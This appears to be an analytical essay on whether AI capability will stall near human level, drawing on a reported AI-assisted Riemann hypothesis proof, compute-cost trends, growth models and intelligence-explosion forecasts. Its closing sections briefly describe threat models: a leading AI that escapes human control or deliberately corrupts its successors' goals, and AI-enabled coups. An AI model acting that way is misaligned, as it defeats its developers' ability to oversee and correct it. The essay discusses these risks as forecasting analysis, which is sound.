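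Alpöge contributed more here than people had to the Erdős result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that he was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he found the situation where they should apply. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the proof repeats one step in a long chain, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have length √X. The proof shows an AI going well beyond the expert who was guiding it, but it does not show what Claude would have done alone, because in Gowers's terms Alpöge gave Claude a hint and may have saved it a very long search.

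The proof is also the clearest answer to the evaluation problem so far. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so people had to judge only the short formal statement of the hypothesis. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted that statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, which rules out the trick from the simulated conference. Several checkers accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

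It is harder to say whether the proof also breaks the abstraction barrier. In March, Tao had said that people prize such problems because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. A new connection would be a spectacular result but could still be a recombination of known concepts. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, who worked on a related problem. Mathematicians are still translating the rest into a form they can learn from. Rubinstein's 265-page guide leaves thirteen intermediate statements without a full written proof. By 25 November there was a version of the Lean proof more than 200 times shorter, which should make it easier to see which ideas are new.

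Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues instead that sceptics can no longer say AI solves just the famous problems that happen to be easy for machines, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before any AI could attempt it. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that models which solve the hardest problems there might still struggle to plan a wedding.

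### Work without an automatic check

Programming includes both kinds of task. A security flaw is easy to confirm, because an attack that exploits it either works or fails. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. But whether code is clear and fits the rest of a project is a matter of judgement.

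If AI improves fastest where a program can grade its work, it will probably learn to write code that passes tests before it learns to write code that a project's maintainers would accept. That gap would be poor evidence of a ceiling, because a single score cannot show where progress will stop. We would also need to know how often maintainers accept a skilled programmer's attempt at the same tasks.

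Researchers are looking for ways to train models on such work. In one common method, a second model grades each answer against written criteria. This is cheap and fast, but it replaces human errors with the grader's errors, and the table above applies to both. Another method, iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, breaks a hard question into smaller ones that weaker judges can handle. It works only if the question divides cleanly, and a bad overall plan can consist of steps that each look sensible.

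Other proposals avoid opinions. Genewein and colleagues suggest contests between AI systems, pairs of systems in which one sets problems for the other, and tests of how far a model can compress data. Compression tests prediction, because a model that predicts measurements better can store them in less space, and scores can keep rising past human level. They also suggest open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but feedback on these is rare and slow. None of these methods yet gives a practical test of general ability above human level, and keeping systems safe while training them this way is also an unsolved problem.

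A medical diagnosis is easier to check than a wedding plan, though no program can verify it the way a proof checker verifies a proof. Later tests often reveal what was wrong with the patient, so developers can train a model on outcomes as well as on doctors' opinions.

Pooling published knowledge could also make such a system better than an ordinary doctor, much as pooling answers helped with the 25 doctors in the earlier example. That would not show that it was better than the profession as a whole. No generalist knows every speciality, so comparing the system with teams of relevant specialists would be a harder test.

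### Where a human-level ceiling could still hold

In mathematics, a system that starts from human data can now do better than people, as AlphaZero's methods had already suggested, so the simplest form of the ceiling is false there. People also don't need to be able to follow an AI's work to trust it, at least where a machine can check the steps. Any argument that AI will face a general stop near human level has to be consistent with these proofs.

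A narrower form of the abstraction barrier remains possible. A model might find any result, however deep, that follows from existing concepts and still be unable to form new concepts as physicists did between Newton and Einstein. Claude's success doesn't settle the question, because human mathematics gave it a very rich set of concepts to start from. The best evidence against the barrier would be a useful new concept that an AI drew from raw measurements in a field where people had no good theory.

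The evaluation problem is the most serious remaining argument for a ceiling, because it also affects groups of systems and because, in many kinds of work, good and bad work look alike for a long time. A company may need years to learn whether a strategy was wise. AI could still exceed most individuals at such work by pooling what people know, but it would have no reliable way to learn much more than that until results came in.

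AI research contains both kinds of work. A program can quickly confirm that new code runs faster or that a small model learned more from the same data. It takes much longer to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, or whether a gain will hold up in the largest models. If the evaluation problem is as hard to solve as it looks, AI could become far better than people at the first kind of work while staying close to expert level at the second. AI could still replace human researchers and keep the loop running, even if it chose projects no better than they do.

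## How much ability is enough to transform the world

A ceiling on AI ability would prevent a transformation only if it were below the level needed for one. That level could be fairly low, because the effect of AI depends on how many copies people can run, how fast each copy works and what it costs, as well as on how clever it is. Even very clever AI might change the world slowly, though, if factories, hospitals and building sites cannot keep up.

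### If AI stopped at human level

Suppose AI became as good as a competent professional at most cognitive tasks and then stopped improving. Its developers could still copy it. Each new doctor takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but running another copy of a trained model requires only more chips.

They could also make it cheaper. At the yearly rates of improvement that Genewein and colleagues use for chips (1.5-fold) and software (threefold), the cost of running a model of a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, which they round down to fourfold. The table shows how the cost of an AI job that takes $1 billion of computing today would change. The last column shows a more pessimistic case in which only chips improve.

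| Years from now | Cost falls fourfold a year | Only chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 | about $250,000 | $88 million |
| 8 | about $15,000 | $39 million |
| 10 | just under $1,000 | $17 million |

Work that only the richest companies can now buy from AI would become a cheap commodity with interchangeable suppliers, as cloth did when machines began to weave it. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization". One of their examples is a recent project in which AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. If the trend holds, almost anyone could eventually start a project like that for a few dollars.

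None of this requires AI to become more capable than it is now, but it does require AI to keep getting more efficient after its abilities level off. The last column shows how much the results depend on those efficiency gains. The prices companies charge for AI of a given ability have lately fallen faster than fourfold a year, by 5 to 13 times on various benchmarks, although competition explains part of the drop.

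If current trends continue, an AI worker that costs $1 million a year to run would be cheaper than a $100,000 professional within two years, and would cost about $1,000 a year after five. But the most useful AI systems may need far more computing power than today's. In contests such as cyber-defence, cheap AI also helps attackers, so both sides may have to keep buying the best systems. Genewein and colleagues still find some degree of cognitive industrialization highly plausible, even if the trends last only another five years.

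### A millionfold gain

Davidson and Houlden begin with a company that has 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, so that together they do as much thinking as 900,000 people. They then apply Ryan Greenblatt's guess about a millionfold gain in effective compute, which is about six years of progress at the recent pace. The company would then have 30 million researchers thinking 120 times as fast as people, and together they would do as much thinking as 3.6 billion people. Each would also be much more capable than the best human expert.

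Greenblatt's original post for Redwood Research, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, uses slightly different numbers, going from 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed to 20 million at 200 times. In both versions, each tenfold gain in effective compute triples the number of copies and makes each one 25% faster. Six such gains multiply the number of copies by about 730 (3⁶) and their speed by about 3.8 (1.25⁶), which Greenblatt rounds to 1,000 and 4.

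Much of the initial 50-fold speed comes from ordinary advantages. Greenblatt allows a factor of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching to a quicker model for easy work. These multiply to 60, which he rounds down.

The gain in quality is harder to estimate. Greenblatt's preferred guess is that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 standard deviations of professional skill, so six such gains would take AI from just below the best humans to about six standard deviations above them. By comparison, the best person in a field of two million is about five standard deviations above the median. The guess is based partly on exam results. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher. Greenblatt warns that returns could diminish sharply just above the human range.

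Suppose AI ability could not exceed that of the best human. The company would still have 30 million top experts, each able to do a year's thinking in three days. Most of the increase in what this workforce can do comes from its numbers and speed, so a limit on quality would remove only part of that increase.

What such a workforce could achieve depends on how often a shortage of thinking holds people back. Greenblatt believes it usually does. He estimates about a 50% chance that the more capable version could bring about a technological revolution within a year, comparable to building almost anything atom by atom, though he is very unsure of this. He also expects such systems to be beyond human control unless people already have much more trustworthy AI to help supervise them.

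### Ten times the pace

Change could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that a constant tenfold speed-up in AI research would be enough to introduce many of the dangers of an explosion.

If a country needs three years to write and pass a law about AI, the systems the law covers would go through thirty years' worth of progress in that time at a tenfold pace, and six years' worth at the doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic. Safety researchers and company boards would have the same problem unless AI sped up their work just as much. Each release could also be a much bigger step, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived.

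A ceiling on AI ability would limit the transformation only if it were close to current ability. Forethought's central estimate is that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit, which would take two and a half years at ten times the recent pace.

### The "normal technology" view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that all this will happen much more slowly. Narayanan restated it in a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). They call AI a "normal" technology but still expect it to be transformative over decades, with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

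They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations change how they work. Narayanan argues that the last stage is the slowest and has hardly begun, even in software engineering, where people have taken up AI unusually quickly.

His main example is electricity. Factories used to have one large steam engine that drove all their machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the factory around an assembly line. This took about 40 years, partly because it also required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training workers.

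Narayanan adds three kinds of evidence from AI itself. For one, his group tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, which includes giving the same result each time and detecting when an answer is wrong, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark can take over the tasks it succeeds on if they are always the same ones, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check all its work.

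He also estimates that writing code is only about a third of a software engineer's job. Engineers have to find out what customers need and take responsibility for what they release. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

Finally, forecasts that professions will vanish have a poor record. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that there would be almost no radiologists left within five years, but there are more now than there were then. The number of translators has stayed about the same, although machine translation came close to human quality years ago.

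This argument is strong for existing organisations, which have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and answer for mistakes, but weaker for people who can avoid those steps. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start, and a criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't need anyone's approval. AI could also help people find new ways of organising work, a search that took factory owners a long time. Narayanan also makes an exception for some future break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement.

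He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. To cure a disease, a superintelligent AI would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. That delay affects when the first results arrive more than how many arrive. If AI proposed a thousand good treatments at once and hospitals could test them side by side, medicine would change little for a decade and then change enormously. A shortage of patients or money would limit the number of new treatments more than the length of each trial would.

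### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a more precise version of this argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them essential and none of them easy to replace with another. They call these tasks "weak links", because the scarcest ones hold back everything else. If machines could suddenly do an unlimited amount of the work that now makes up a share s of the economy, total output would rise by a factor of

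(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and they take all cognitive labour to be about a third:

| Work done without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 1% more output | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti's central figure for cognitive labour is 18%. By their calculation, if AI did infinite amounts of accounting, law, programming and design, the country would be less than a fifth richer, because people would still need houses, meals and nursing care.

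But the formula leaves out two large effects. First, it holds the output of every other task fixed, as if the people whose jobs AI takes over did no other work. Labour receives about two thirds of national income, and cognitive work accounts for half of that. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, those jobs would have twice as many workers, and the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. Second, the formula holds technology constant, though millions of AI researchers would presumably invent better ways to build houses.

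Jones and Tonetti include both effects in a second model, in which automation helps produce ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth rises slowly, to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

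They suggest that such tasks might include running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people always had to do some of the work, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people get better at it. But the economy could be far larger by then. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, machines did 81% of tasks and earned 42% of income. Suppose machines did 95% of tasks without limit and everyone worked on the other 5%. With human productivity unchanged, output in their model would be

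(0.19/0.05)^(1/0.7) × (1/0.58)^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 8.5

times today's. At the usual 2% a year, that much growth would take over a century. So even permanent weak links are compatible with a transformed economy, although they prevent endless acceleration.

These results depend heavily on σ and on a measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti call that measure "heroic" because they built it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. The model would also be hard to test early, because in the version that continues the historical pattern, the economy looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything.

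Still, the basic point about bottlenecks is convincing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but agrees with Jones that it will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to their different views of these bottlenecks.

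Weak links do not limit harm in the same way they limit growth. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy grow quickly, but it can do great damage by breaking one. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A catastrophe may therefore require much less ability than a boom, and AI could reach that level while the growth figures still looked ordinary.

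### Factories that build factories

People who expect faster growth reply that AI could also do the physical work. They call the result an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Roughly human skill at both thinking and manual work would be enough for this, because people already build factories, but the machines would have to be cheap enough to make in large numbers.

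The process would probably begin with AI that directs human workers, for instance by telling an average electrician what the best electrician would do next. That could raise output several times over, but the gains would not compound, because the number of workers is limited. Compounding starts when robots can do all the work of making more robots, including mining the metal and running the power stations.

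According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment. If they made only more plant and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years. This estimate may be too short, since manufacturers also rely on mines, railways and much else that would have to grow with them, or too long, since better management and round-the-clock work could make existing factories more productive.

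Each doubling could also make the next one faster, because manufacturers usually learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them. Suppose the stock doubles in a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so the stock would grow 512-fold in just over five years. If the doubling time fell more gradually, or stopped falling, the stock would grow much more slowly.

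Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* applies the same reasoning to computer chips. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, and better robot designs add to that. Forethought therefore thinks progress is about 90% likely to accelerate eventually if AI automates software, chip design and chip production together, compared with about 50% if it automates software alone. These estimates don't account for regulation or conflict. The feedback loop that includes chip production would start slowly, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

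Forethought cites fruit flies as evidence that much faster doubling is physically possible. A fly takes about a week to grow from an egg and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so the number of flies, and of fly brains, can double in days. But a fruit fly cannot make a computer chip or follow instructions, so its growth rate is weak evidence of how fast a useful factory could copy itself.

Jones and Tonetti's model also predicts explosive growth once machines can do every task, because output then depends only on machines, and machines can make more of themselves. The two sides disagree mainly about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) projects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% it cites for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it forecasts earlier automation. An economy doubles in under three years at 30%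 annual growth, in under six years at 13%, and in 35 years at 2%.

So even the economists' extreme case would transform the world within a working life. The best argument for a slower path is that some physical tasks may resist automation for decades. Progress in robotics is the best test of that argument, because success at reasoning alone would be weak evidence of how soon a robot could rewire an old house.

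### Leaders and followers

Levelling off also affects who holds power. While a feedback loop is running fast, a small head start can become an enormous lead in ability, but followers can catch up once the leader slows down.

The illustrative run of Davidson and Houlden's model shows both effects. Suppose a rival company has as many chips as the leader and follows exactly the same path, but starts 7.6 months later:

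| Months since the leader began | Leader's software compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 7.6 | 1 million times better |
| 11 | about 19,000 times |
| 16 | about 60 times |
| 28 | about 3 times |
| 50 | about 1.5 times |

In the model, better software is equivalent to more copies, so a rival with three times the leader's chips could match the leader at month 28. At month 7.6, the rival would have needed a million times the leader's chips.

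A shorter delay matters far less. At month 7.6, a rival three months behind would trail about 90-fold, and one a month behind would trail less than fourfold. Leaks, stolen models and staff who change jobs would narrow the gap further. In a loop without a ceiling, the gap would not close by itself. The leader would stay ahead by the same factor under steady exponential growth, and by a rising factor under hyperbolic growth.

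In the example, the leader is more than a thousand times ahead for nearly ten months. Whether the later catching up matters depends on what happens in those months. A chip factory takes years to build, so the leader could not turn much of its advantage into factories in that time. It could act much faster through computer networks or politics. Forethought warns that the people in charge of the leading project might use AI to stage a coup, and a government that had seized control could keep it after its software stopped improving. If the leader destroyed a rival's data centres, the damage could also outlast the lead that made the attack possible.

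A lead could also become permanent if the two companies had different ceilings. Ord asks whether all intelligence explosions need to end at the same level, since one might stop at the limits of neural networks while another found something better. Or the leader could invest its early profits in chips and robots, and if these multiplied on their own, a temporary lead in software would become a head start in an industrial explosion, which might not level off for decades.

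A third danger is that the leading AI might not do what its developers want. Ord notes that one such system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Its goals could then long outlast its lead in ability, and if rivals copied its software, they might copy the goals too.

The height of the software ceiling also affects which countries gain power. If software alone could take AI far above human level, Forethought expects power to go to whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly a single company. If software progress levelled off early, further gains would depend on better chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would then have more influence, because the leading AI companies rely on their chip industries.

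Forethought considers it fairly plausible that software will improve about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then more slowly, and that a longer industrial expansion will follow. Those behind in software would have time to catch up, and power would shift towards countries that can build mines, power stations and factories quickly. China and the Gulf states could do well. Forethought suggests that authoritarian governments in general might have an advantage, since they can permit construction more freely and may be able to make their populations save more.
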